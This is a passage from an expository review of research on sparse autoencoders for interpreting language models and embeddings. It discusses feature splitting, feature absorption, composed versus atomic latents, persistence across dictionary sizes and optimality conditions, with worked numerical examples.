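An atom counts as recovered if some latent's direction is close to the atom's and that latent's activity, with a suitable cut-off, detects the atom with a high F1 score. The constant $C$ depends on $K$ and on how close the directions must be, but not on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, the tail mass shrinks, more atoms qualify, starting with the most common, and those that already qualified still do.

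Suppose prevalence falls off as $1/i^2$, so that the tenth atom is a hundred times rarer than the first. If the list of atoms is very long, $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the condition becomes $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. If $C$ is 4, a dictionary of 4,096 latents is guaranteed to contain the 32 most common atoms, and one of 131,072 is guaranteed to contain the top 181. Making the dictionary 32 times larger therefore makes the guaranteed list less than six times longer, so the list makes up a smaller share of the latents.

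The theorem also assumes that each input has exactly $K$ active atoms, that their strengths vary freely, and that no atom always occurs with another. Some assumption like the last is unavoidable because, as Zhao also points out, reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together.

The constant $C$ is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing at realistic sizes. With $K = 32$, the smallest number of active latents in the experiments, the constants in the proof multiply to more than $10^{3000}$. An atom that is active on only one of 90 million texts has a prevalence of about $10^{-8}$, so the inequality could hold only if the dictionary left out no atoms. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and checked them in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so the derivation is probably sound. They call the guarantee fairly weak and suspect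 that a better one exists.

In simulations, Peng and colleagues generated 512-dimensional vectors from 4,096 known directions, with exactly 8 active in each vector, and trained TopK SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on them. In the main setting, where the SAEs also had 8 active latents, 94% to 96% of the latents in the smaller dictionaries had a counterpart with matching activity in every larger one. This share fell sharply when the SAEs had far too few active latents. So if atoms exist and the researcher knows $K$, SAEs do much better than the theorem requires.

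### Parents, children and molecules

Theorem 2 does not apply to an atom that implies another, as "dog" implies "pet". Theorem 3 extends the result to families of one parent and two children, where the parent is active whenever either child is and exactly one child is active at a time. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers all three members of every sufficiently common family. The condition for being sufficiently common has the same form as before, except that the tail starts after the first $m/3$ families because each family needs three latents.

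However, Theorem 3 covers only when each latent is active. It does not settle the directions, because for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_{\text{pet}}\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}\,a_{\text{dog}} = (z_{\text{pet}} + \lambda z_{\text{dog}})\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}\,(a_{\text{dog}} - \lambda a_{\text{pet}}).$$

Both sides describe the same vector using two latents that are active on the same inputs. But subtracting the "dog" latent on the left removes only the dog component, while subtracting it on the right also adds some "pet". An explanation's claim about when a latent is active would therefore hold in both dictionaries, but its claim about the latent's effect on the output could change.

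With $\lambda = -1$, the same equation describes absorption. The "dog" latent then also carries the "pet" direction, and the strength of the "pet" latent is $z_{\text{pet}} - z_{\text{dog}}$, which is zero if the two are equally strong. Peng and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent. The difference would then be negative, but SAE activations cannot be negative. If "starts with S" is never weaker than "short" in a real model, their theorem does not imply that absorption will disappear.

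Peng and colleagues explain why parents go missing by introducing molecules, which are latents whose directions mix several atoms. Suppose only one latent is available for "pet", "cat" and "dog". Its best direction is then mostly "pet" with some "cat" and "dog", and it is active for all three. With two latents, one represents "pet and cat" and the other "pet and dog", so no latent covers pets in general. With three, each atom can have its own latent, including "pet". They call the loss of the parent at intermediate sizes mesoscale feature splitting.

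If all strengths equal 1, as in the worked example, two latents reconstruct both animals exactly with one latent active each time, so a third would not improve the reconstruction. Training favors a third latent when the strengths differ on some inputs. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and an input has "pet" at 1 and "cat" at 0.5. The "pet and cat" latent can do no better than 0.75 for each, which leaves a squared error of 0.125. Separate latents for "pet" and "cat" remove this error, but only if the SAE allows both to be active at once. Whether the parent latent returns therefore depends on the sparsity setting as well as on dictionary size.

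The clearest real case again involves first letters. For each dictionary, Peng and colleagues picked the latent that best detected words beginning with "a", then measured its recall, the share of such words on which it was active, for four two-letter beginnings:

| Latents | Active latents ($k$) | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
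| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the dictionary of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those words, and their directions contained part of the "a" direction. The largest dictionary had both latents for these beginnings and a general "a" latent. Chanin et al. and SAEBench found that absorption got worse as dictionaries grew to 65,000 latents, so a recovery at a larger size would change the interpretation of those results.

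But $k$ also rose from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave smaller dictionaries 128 active latents, the dip in the parent's score disappeared, and they concluded that splitting may be mainly a result of allowing too few active latents. They ran this control at 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents but not at 2,048, so the worst row of the table has no direct comparison. The experiment is good evidence that a parent can come back, but it only weakly supports dictionary size as the cause.

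The molecule account also covers latents that respond to several loosely related things. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the dictionary of 131,072 had a separate latent for each. Peng and colleagues used the larger dictionary's latents as stand-ins for atoms and found that five of them gave a readable summary of the original latent's direction. However, the full approximation needed 17, and no independent evidence shows that these latents are atomic.

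Molecules that share an atom should have similar directions, which need not be true of the atoms themselves. Among latents for the beginnings of words with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072, although $k$ also doubled. Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, where latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They predict that these latents are molecules with a shared San Francisco atom, and that the sparsity penalty was too strong even with 34 million latents. They could not test this because they had no way to retrain those SAEs with a weaker penalty.

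### Persistence across sizes

If common atoms stay in the dictionary once it has recovered them, many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines can use to find texts with similar content. The two models' vectors have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, respectively. The training data consisted of about 90 million texts from 13 collections of questions, answers and passages.

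They trained TopK SAEs at nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents, and raised $k$ from 32 to 64 and then 128 along the way. For each pair of sizes they looked for the largest one-to-one pairing of latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A latent is persistent if it has a partner in every larger dictionary. To check the effect of $k$, they also retrained three of the smaller dictionaries with $k = 128$ and compared them with the original larger ones:

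| Latents (original $k$) | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, $k = 128$ | Nemotron, $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 (32) | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 (64) | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

The result for 4,096 latents is the most impressive, because a latent counted as persistent only if it had a match in each of five separately trained dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by their activity instead of their direction, the shares were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

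Leask and colleagues had found that 43% of the latents in a dictionary of 1,536 had no close match in one of 768. The two results are compatible, because a larger dictionary can keep everything in the smaller one and still be almost half new.

The control shows that persistence depends on the sparsity setting. When the smaller dictionary had more active latents, persistence fell in five of the six comparisons, by up to 16 percentage points. It remained well above zero, so raising $k$ with size cannot have produced the whole effect. But in the comparison for 4,096 latents, most of the larger dictionaries still had $k = 64$ or 128, and a series with the same $k$ at every size might give different figures.

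About 30% of the latents in the dictionaries of 4,096, and more than half of those in the dictionaries of 32,768, did not persist at a larger size. Some of this loss occurs even without a change of size. For the Gemini embeddings, a second training run at the same size matched only 87.0% of latents at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. At 32,768, therefore, moving to a larger dictionary lost few more latents than retraining did. In the simulations, where the data were built from atoms, over 90% of latents had a counterpart with matching activity, even with a stricter cut-off of 0.8. Real embeddings are either less neatly structured than the simulated vectors or harder to train on.

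Matching latents by direction can also miss a change in which inputs activate them. The "a" latents in the dictionaries of size 2,048 and 131,072 pointed in largely the same direction, so they would probably count as a match. But the smaller dictionary's latent was inactive on three quarters of the "ab" words, while the larger dictionary's was active on 95% of them.

Common latents persisted more often than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one between 80% and 92% of the time. This relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. However, frequency could have this effect even if there were no atoms, because training adjusts a common latent far more often and so has more chances to settle on the same direction.

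A comparison with clustering is harder to explain this way. K-means clustering sorts the texts into a chosen number of groups, and the groups get smaller as that number rises. In the SAEs, the number of broad latents stayed about the same as the dictionary grew, and most of the additional latents were narrow. Peng and colleagues caution that the size and $k$ of a dictionary partly determine this pattern.

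### Persistence across training texts

Atoms that are common in two bodies of text should appear in dictionaries trained on either. For each embedding model, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the full collection, on sources with and without Wikipedia material, and on two random halves of the sources. When they compared pairs of dictionaries, between 26% and 59% of the directions in one had a match in the other.

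For comparison, they ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the same texts. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. At most 15% of its directions had a match, with a median of 1%, so the similarity of the texts alone probably doesn't explain the overlap between SAEs. But PCA is a weak baseline, because its directions have to be perpendicular and those with similar variance can rotate freely when the data change slightly. Only two of the ten pairs of training sets had no texts in common, so the range of 26% to 59% mostly describes dictionaries trained on some of the same texts.

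Bricken and colleagues thought features might exist beyond individual models, and Peng and colleagues consider the same idea. Between the largest dictionaries for Gemini and Nemotron, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents had strongly correlated activity (0.7 or more), including latents for mechanical bearings, butter and sign languages. The number of such pairs rose with dictionary size, but their share generally fell. These matches are evidence for a shared core, but more than nine tenths of the latents in the largest dictionaries had no close match.

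### Known hierarchies

The remaining prediction is that a large enough dictionary has latents for both general features and their special cases. Peng and colleagues tested this with three sets of labels: the first one or two letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species from kingdom down to genus. For each category, they used half the data to choose the best latent and cut-off, and the other half to calculate an F1 score.

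At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. If larger dictionaries only replaced general latents with specific ones, the scores for kingdoms, continents and first letters should have fallen. The number of parent-child pairs in which both had a good latent also rose.

The geography result is less direct than the other two. No dictionary could reliably detect the continent from a city's name, so Peng and colleagues embedded two questions for each city, one about its country and one about its continent. A "France" latent and a "Europe" latent may therefore both exist without being active on the same text. The two largest dictionaries also had the most active latents, and more latents to choose from.

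They also searched the largest Gemini dictionary for hierarchies without using labels, by looking for pairs where one latent was nearly always active when the other was. This gave 114,762 pairs, which form chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane. But a parent could qualify even if it was inactive on more than a fifth of its child's inputs, so the pairs could include general latents with many exceptions, like the one that missed "short".

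### Embeddings and running models

Most explanations that use SAEs concern activations inside a language model, which later layers use to produce text. A text embedding is the model's final output. Researchers can test when its latents are active, but there are no later layers in which to test their effects. The experiments therefore support only claims about what the latents mean and when they are active. Peng and colleagues name activations inside language models as a natural next step.

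Training shapes an embedding so that texts with similar content have similar vectors, which may favour the broad topics that persisted here. A vector inside a language model also has to carry information about spelling, grammar and position for predicting the next few tokens, which is a reason to expect different results. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined GPT-2 small on the task of working out which of two named people receives something. Binary properties split into many small latents without a clear interpretation, and the SAEs' latents gave less control over the model than directions learned from labels. Those SAEs are old and small, so Peng and colleagues could reply that the SAEs had too few latents or too strict a sparsity setting.

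The experiments also don't measure how much of each embedding the SAEs leave out, even though the postulate requires an exact sum. They compare latents with each other and with labels. Dictionaries could agree on most of their latents while all missing the same part of the embedding, and matching latents would not reveal the omission.

### What the view implies for an account written at one size

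If latent 212 in the invented "Celsius" account matches an atom, the dictionary of 64,000 should contain a latent with nearly the same direction and activity, and the account should carry over unchanged. If latent 212 is a molecule, the larger dictionary should contain its parts. The account becomes more detailed if all the parts contribute to "Celsius". But even if atoms exist, the account fails if latent 212 was a mixture of "metric recipe" and "number between 100 and 250", and only the number matters.

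A researcher with only one dictionary cannot tell which latents are atoms. Evidence from embeddings suggests that an explanation is more likely to survive a change of dictionary size if it relies on common latents rather than rare ones. An explanation that needs several latents is less likely to survive than the 70% figure suggests. If each of five latents had an independent 70% chance of persisting, all five would persist only 17% of the time.

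If the molecule account is right, a general latent that has no counterpart in a somewhat larger dictionary may reappear in one that is larger still or has more active latents. Researchers should therefore search those dictionaries too before drawing the usual conclusion that the explanation depended on the choice of dictionary.

The view is hard to refute because one can blame any missing latent on too small a dictionary or the wrong $k$, and nobody knows the true $K$ of a real model. Peng and colleagues offer one possible guide, adjusting $k$ until the latents' directions are as close to perpendicular as possible, but their own experiments used a preset schedule. In a stricter test, researchers would use such a rule to set $k$ before looking at any matches, and would state in advance how many latents must persist.

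## The view that the level of detail comes from the training objective

In the experiment on words beginning with "a", the general latent stopped disappearing when the smaller dictionaries had more active latents. This fits a second view of splitting, that the narrow latents in a large dictionary come mostly from the sparsity penalty. The model may represent a fairly short list of properties, but an SAE with spare latents uses them for increasingly narrow combinations of those properties because that lowers its loss. If so, a larger dictionary contains more detail than the model does.

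### The saving from composed latents

The coloured shapes show how this works in numbers. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1, and a blue square contains each at strength 1. The six-latent dictionary, with one latent per colour and shape, describes it with two latents at activity 1, so the L1 penalty counts 2. The nine-latent dictionary has a latent for blue squares, whose direction also has length 1:

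$$a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}} = \sqrt{2}\,\cdot\,\frac{a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

Using one composed latent instead of two separate ones reduces the penalty from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), or by 29%. Both descriptions are exact, so accuracy is unchanged.

A dictionary with six entries does better with simple latents, because six composed ones would leave three of the nine coloured shapes without a latent. With nine entries, composed latents do better. This switch requires no change in the model. As Leask and colleagues note, it also doesn't require blue things to be square more often than chance. The reduction in sparsity penalty grows with the number of properties present at once. Three perpendicular properties incur a penalty of 3 when represented separately and 1.73 when represented together. But with three values each, they need 27 composed latents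 instead of 9 simple ones, so only a larger dictionary can achieve this reduction.

Demian Till made an early version of this argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. He imagined a model with two common features that often occur together and a third that is rare. An SAE with three latents could learn one for each feature, or it could learn the first alone, the second alone and the two together, and omit the third. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the composed latent lowers the loss by about 0.06 whenever the common features occur together. Omitting the rare feature adds about 0.9 to the loss whenever it occurs, since the squared error rises by 1 and the penalty falls by 0.1. The SAE therefore has a lower loss without the rare feature if the common features occur together more than about 15 times as often as the rare one occurs. Composition can thus cause incompleteness as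 well as narrow latents.

Adding a fourth latent would bring back the rare feature if the two common features always occurred in the same proportion. Till argued that if their proportions vary, the SAE may instead use the extra latent for another mixture of the two common features.

Till applied this to the latents for "the" found by Bricken and colleagues, who had suggested that a latent for "the" in mathematical prose summarises many finer true features. He suggested instead that the true features are broader than the latents: "the current token is 'the'", "this is mathematical prose" and "the topic is topology". A small dictionary has room for a latent for the common combination of the first two, and a larger one has room for a latent for all three together. This would also explain why the latents have similar directions. If the components are perpendicular and equally strong, "the in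 mathematics" and "the in physics" have a cosine of 0.5 because they share "the".

As a test, Till proposed penalising similar decoder directions during training. If this made reconstruction much worse, true features would probably not be close to perpendicular; otherwise, the SAE might find features that it had previously left out in favour of combinations. A reader tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents and reported that the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, at nearly the same L0. The similar directions were therefore not essential to good reconstruction, but this does not show that the directions learned under the penalty matched the model's features any better.

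Besides a composed latent, the saving can also produce specific latents that replace a general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. If the model's behaviour depends on punctuation in general, an explanation written with the larger dictionary has to list the marks separately and doesn't show that the model treats them alike.

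### Special cases cost even less

If one property implies another, the SAE can achieve the same reduction in the penalty without additional latents. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular directions and a text about a labrador contains both at strength 1. With one latent for each, the penalty is 2. If the "labrador" latent's direction instead includes "dog", that latent alone can represent the text, and the penalty falls to 1.41. The "dog" latent still activates on poodles and terriers, so the dictionary has two latents as before and its reconstructions remain exact. But the "dog" latent no longer activates on labradors, which is called feature absorption.

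This exchange does not work for "blue" and "square" because, while every labrador is a dog, not every square is blue. Replacing the "square" latent with a "blue square" latent would therefore spoil the reconstruction of red squares.

Combining a general property with a special case removes the largest share of the general property's sparsity penalty when the special case is strong. With "labrador" at strength 8 and "dog" at 1, the penalty is 9 for separate latents and $\sqrt{65}$, about 8.06, for a combined one. Combining them therefore removes 94% of the penalty that "dog" would add. The combined direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with "dog", the same value that Chanin and colleagues measured between their "short" latent and the probe for words that start with S. A small component of the general property in a specific latent's decoder direction can therefore explain why the general latent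 doesn't fire at all.

This arithmetic may also explain why absorption was more common in larger dictionaries. They have more latents for specific words, such as "short", that can absorb a general feature like "starts with S".

### What an optimal dictionary cannot contain

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) generalises these examples. It studies the loss with an L1 penalty but without an encoder, so the activities can take whatever non-negative values minimise the loss. It examines which dictionaries are locally optimal, meaning no small change would lower the loss.

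Consider a parent latent with activity $f_p$ and a child latent with activity $f_c$, such as "pet" and "dog", and let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions. Adding a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the parent's direction to the child's and reducing the parent's activity by $\varepsilon f_c$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Once the child's direction is rescaled to length 1, the L1 penalty has changed in proportion to $-\varepsilon f_c (1 - \cos\theta)$, so it falls unless the two directions are identical. This step is possible if the parent is active whenever the child is. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a pair in which one latent is active only when the other is.

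If the child sometimes occurs alone, the step would make the parent's activity negative on those inputs, which an SAE does not allow. The SAE could avoid this by raising the parent's activity by a constant on every input and cancelling the effect with $b_d$, but it would pay for that constant everywhere. Comparing the cost with the saving gives the condition for a stable pair:

$$\max_{\text{inputs with } f_p = 0} f_c \;\ge\; (1 - \cos\theta)\,\cdot\,\text{average } f_c .$$

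The child has to be active enough on at least one input where the parent is inactive. If the parent and child directions are perpendicular, the child's activation on that input has to be at least its average over all inputs.

Dorrell proves a stronger condition that compares each latent with all the others at once:

$$-\cos\theta_i \in \mathrm{Conv}\left\{ \frac{f(x) - \bar f}{\bar f} \;:\; f_i(x) = 0 \right\}.$$

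Here $\cos\theta_i$ is the list of cosines between latent $i$'s direction and every direction in the dictionary, $\bar f$ is the list of average activities, and the division is entry by entry. $\mathrm{Conv}$ is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the listed points. So some weighted average of the activity patterns on inputs where latent $i$ is off must equal the list of negative cosines.

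Mutually exclusive categories with perpendicular directions pass the test, provided that some inputs contain none of them. A hierarchy can therefore become stable in two ways. In splitting, a separate latent for each breed replaces the "dog" latent. In absorption, the "dog" latent remains but represents only dogs whose breed has no latent of its own.

The condition does not contain $\lambda$. A weaker L1 penalty makes the reduction in loss smaller but never turns it into an increase, so adjusting the penalty cannot make a strict hierarchy stable. A TopK SAE, however, has no penalty for a second active latent as long as the total stays within $k$. This fits the experiment on "a" words, where TopK SAEs with a larger $k$ kept the general latent.

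"Blue" and "square" meet the condition because each occurs at full strength without the other. Six simple latents are therefore stable in a dictionary of that size, and only additional latents can displace them.

### Growth without a natural end

Suppose two latents with different directions are active on an input. If there are latents to spare, the SAE can replace the pair with one latent that points along their sum. Because the directions differ, the sum of the two vectors is shorter than their combined length, so the replacement lowers the sparsity penalty. With enough latents, there is therefore an optimal dictionary with a separate latent for every data point, except that data points in the same direction from $b_d$ can share one.

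Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return the model's true features. With an optimal SAE and an L1 penalty, such a dictionary would instead be close to a list of the training data.

Dorrell also derives a rule for when growth stops. In the notation used here, no additional latent lowers the loss once

$$\max_x \|x - \hat{x}\| \le \lambda / 2 .$$

The L1 penalty makes each active latent fall short of its ideal value by $\lambda/2$, or 0.05 if $\lambda$ is 0.1. If two perpendicular latents describe a blue square, their shortfalls combine into an error of length 0.071. This exceeds the limit of $\lambda/2$ (Dorrell writes the penalty weight as $2\lambda$, so his limit is $\lambda$), so adding a latent for blue squares would lower the loss. With that latent, the error is 0.05, and adding another would not lower the loss further. If all colours and shapes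 have strength 1, the dictionary stops growing at nine latents.

If the strengths vary, the vectors lie on many rays and the dictionary can keep growing. So the way feature strengths vary together determines whether an SAE would reach a natural stopping point. Few activation vectors in a language model are likely to share a ray exactly.

Real dictionaries are far from this limit. Leask and colleagues trained theirs on 300 million tokens, and their largest had one latent for about every 3,000 tokens. The limit shows which way the training objective pushes dictionaries of ordinary size, but not what fraction of their latents are composed.

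A simpler case shows that the number of latents need not match the number of features. Sun and colleagues (2025) had found that some very active latents in SAEs on Gemma 2 came in pairs with opposite directions, and that the pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative activities. Dorrell finds that, when the penalty is small, the optimal SAE uses one latent for a single quantity if that quantity stays at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, and two otherwise. A researcher who counted latents would count the same quantity once or twice, depending on how often it rises above its minimum and whether the SAE allows negative activities.

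### Checks on GPT-2

Dorrell tested whether trained SAEs satisfy these conditions, using a dictionary of 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and about 65,000 tokens of the kind of web text it was trained on. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of the tokens, which gives 14 million ordered pairs. None violated the condition. Including latents active on at least 0.2% of tokens raised the number to 77 million pairs, and still none violated it. A partial search of larger groups, with up to 100 other latents, found no violations either.

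The same dictionary did violate the conditions on unfamiliar data. It had 22 failing pairs on activations from layer 6 and 146 on those from layer 4. Pairs also failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. One latent responded to foreign expressions in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French text it was active so widely that a latent for words like "as" and "like" was never active without it. On English text, such grammar latents were almost always active without the foreign-expression latent. A researcher who studied the two latents only on French text would see a hierarchy that does not exist in English.

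These violations show that the test can fail, but it is still easy to pass. If a latent is active on 0.5% of tokens, its average activation over all tokens is about 1/200 of its average when active. For perpendicular directions, one clear activation without the parent is therefore enough to pass. The 14 million passes rule out little beyond strict hierarchies among common latents. They also exclude most latents as specific as "short", for which absorption matters most, because few individual words make up 0.2% of a text.

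The result is compatible with the 114,762 parent-child pairs that Peng and colleagues found in their largest Gemini dictionary. Their criterion allowed exceptions, and a single exception can be enough to satisfy Dorrell's condition. The SAEs also differ in that Peng and colleagues used TopK, while the GPT-2 dictionary was trained with an L1 penalty.

### Taking decoder directions apart

If large dictionaries contain composed latents, it should be possible to recover the parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on the model's activations. They trained a meta-SAE to approximate each of the 49,152 decoder directions in one GPT-2 dictionary as a sum of a few directions from a set of 2,304, which they called meta-latents. Each decoder direction used about 4 meta-latents on average, and these sums explained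 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

The "Einstein" latent used meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. An "Android" latent used mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test such descriptions on more latents, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, while guessing would get 20% right. But the four wrong options were random latents, so the test was fairly easy, and GPT-4o-mini did not have to tell Einstein from Max Planck, for example.

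The meta-latents also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is the best evidence that latents in a large dictionary are partly combinations of those in a smaller one.

The meta-latents leave 45% of the variance unexplained. For a typical direction of length 1, the remainder has length about 0.67, compared with about 0.75 for the part that the meta-latents reconstruct. The remainder could contain a direction specific to Einstein, which the model would need to distinguish him from other famous German scientists. It could also contain more shared parts, since four meta-latents may be too few, or errors from the training of the original SAE. If it contains a direction specific to Einstein, the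 "Einstein" latent would combine an atomic feature with several others that usually accompany it. Replacing the latent with the listed parts would then lose what is specific to Einstein.

A successful decomposition also doesn't establish which dictionary is more basic. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, describing latents in a small dictionary as sums of latents in a large one. The coloured shapes show why both can work. "Blue square" is exactly the sum of "blue" and "square", but adding the directions for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles also gives approximately "blue", with a cosine of 0.87. If "blue" is the real feature, the two decompositions differ only in the remainder, which is zero for "blue square" and nonzero for "blue". The meta-SAE result leaves 45% unexplained, so this test cannot show which dictionary is more basic.

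### Trained dictionaries and optimal ones

The arguments from optimality assume that training gets close to the best possible dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In some settings, half of the features were child features that occurred only with a parent feature. Plascencia cites a mathematical result that, for a single parent and child, the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the combination. He measured how often SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered every feature and how often they merged two features into one latent.

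None of 200 training runs produced full recovery or merged latents. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but for a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity to the feature of only 0.47 to 0.73, below the 0.95 that counted as recovery. Training for twice as long in one setting raised this similarity from 0.727 to 0.729. A further 3,300 runs with a more common training method, covering all combinations of settings, also produced neither outcome.

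So optimality results do not automatically apply to trained SAEs. But these SAEs were unlike those researchers use to explain language models. In the settings with 256 latents, between about 75 and 125 were active per input, more than the 64 dimensions of the data and 12 to 28 times the number of features present. With so many latents active, the SAEs had not found any sparse description. Peng and colleagues had far more success using TopK SAEs on data with 8 active features in 512 dimensions. Plascencia also points out that the study trained an encoder, which the theory of the two-feature case leaves out, and that nested children were rarer than other features, so the effects of nesting and rarity are hard to separate.

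The failure also affects the case for atomic features, because the recovery principle applies only to dictionaries with nearly the lowest possible loss, and an SAE that does not find the best composed dictionary may not find the best atomic one either. Experiments on language models are more informative here. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, as the optimality argument predicts even if no SAE reaches the optimum exactly.

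### Fixed or varying strengths

Peng and colleagues illustrate the case for atomic features with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would also need a word such as "nosidewalk", and would save nothing over using "tree" and "sidewalk". This argument is persuasive if the vocabulary is small, but a larger one can include "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree", and then "sidewalktree" still shortens the description of the usual view.

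Their theorems avoid this problem by excluding many composed dictionaries from the comparison. Leaving out a common scaling factor, four of the composed latents satisfy

$$\text{blue square} + \text{red circle} = \text{blue circle} + \text{red square},$$

because both sides contain one blue, one red, one square and one circle. The four directions are therefore linearly dependent. The lower restricted isometry property forbids this for any group of up to $2k$ latents, so it excludes every dictionary with these four latents if $k$ is 2 or more. For $k = 1$ it covers only pairs, and the composed latents satisfy it. The assumption that the strengths are rich then has to exclude them instead.

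Ordinary SAE training does not enforce the property. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that it is very difficult to enforce on a learned dictionary because there are so many combinations. With 4,096 latents and $k = 32$, there are about $10^{142}$ groups of 64 to check. The paper therefore uses a weaker version, which covers only the groups formed by combining two activity patterns that actually occur. The four latents would fail even this version if one text mentioned a blue square and a red circle and another mentioned a blue circle and a red square.

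Those two texts also give a reason to take composed latents seriously. If a model represented only the four simple properties, both texts would produce the same sum, which would not indicate which shape was blue. A model that can distinguish the two texts must represent something more, and a "blue square" latent might describe it correctly. Composed latents may therefore be products of the penalty in some cases and features of the model in others.

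The assumption about strengths is easier to test. One composed latent is enough if blue and square always have equal strength, but not if their strengths vary independently. With blue at strength 2 and square at strength 1, the "blue square" latent alone leaves a squared error of at least 0.5, and an exact description needs a second latent:

$$2\,a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}} = a_{\text{blue}} + \sqrt{2}\,\cdot\,\frac{a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

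This uses two active latents, as many as "blue" and "square" would, so the composed latent doesn't help a TopK SAE with a large enough $k$. But it still lowers the L1 penalty from 3 to 2.41. Independent strengths therefore remove the composed latent's advantage in the number of active latents but not in total activity. Each theory could be right about different SAEs, since the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty and the embedding dictionaries of Peng and colleagues used TopK.

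But the type of penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption also increased with dictionary size in TopK SAEs. Peng and colleagues could reply that $k$ was too small in those SAEs, or that the features' strengths were not independent.

To test this directly, researchers could choose two properties that linear probes detect reliably and measure whether the ratio of their strengths stays nearly constant on inputs that have both. They would then train L1 and TopK SAEs of the same size on the same activations. If the ratio varies widely and only the L1 SAEs learn composed latents, the composition comes from the L1 penalty. If TopK SAEs with a generous $k$ also learn them, either the model represents the combination or the theory of atomic features is wrong about which latents such SAEs tend to learn.

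The important measurement for parents and children is how weak the parent can be relative to the child. Peng and colleagues assume that the ratio of the parent's strength to the child's can come arbitrarily close to zero. If "dog" is always at least a fifth as strong as "labrador", an SAE with an L1 penalty can still move that fifth into the "labrador" latent. The "dog" latent would then stay active on most labradors but at reduced strength, so removing it would change the output too little.

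Researchers can also check a particular explanation without settling the general question. Suppose a larger dictionary has a latent for metric baking recipes, and removing it makes "Celsius" less likely. If probes provide separate directions for "metric" and "baking", researchers can remove each separately. If removing "metric" reduces the probability of "Celsius" as much as removing the latent did, and removing "baking" has no effect, the latent is narrower than the cause of the behaviour, and the explanation should mention only metric units.

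## The view that the real unit is a group, a hierarchy or a curved surface

The two views discussed so far both look for the model's features among single latents, though they disagree about which latents match those features. On a third view, splitting shows real structure in the model, and explaining behaviour one latent at a time is a mistake. The base64 latents, for example, differ in ways that matter for some predictions, but they also form a family that may stay the same as the dictionary grows. Researchers have tried to describe such families as groups of latents, hierarchies, and curved surfaces in activation space.

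### Clusters of related latents

Bricken and colleagues plotted the decoder directions from the three dictionaries in their base64 comparison on one two-dimensional map that placed similar directions close together. The base64 latents from all three dictionaries formed one cluster, and the Arabic latents formed another. Larger dictionaries had more latents in a cluster, but the cluster remained.

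They suspected that latents cluster mainly because the model uses similar directions for latents that have similar effects on the output. The base64 latents for letters and digits, for example, have similar effects.

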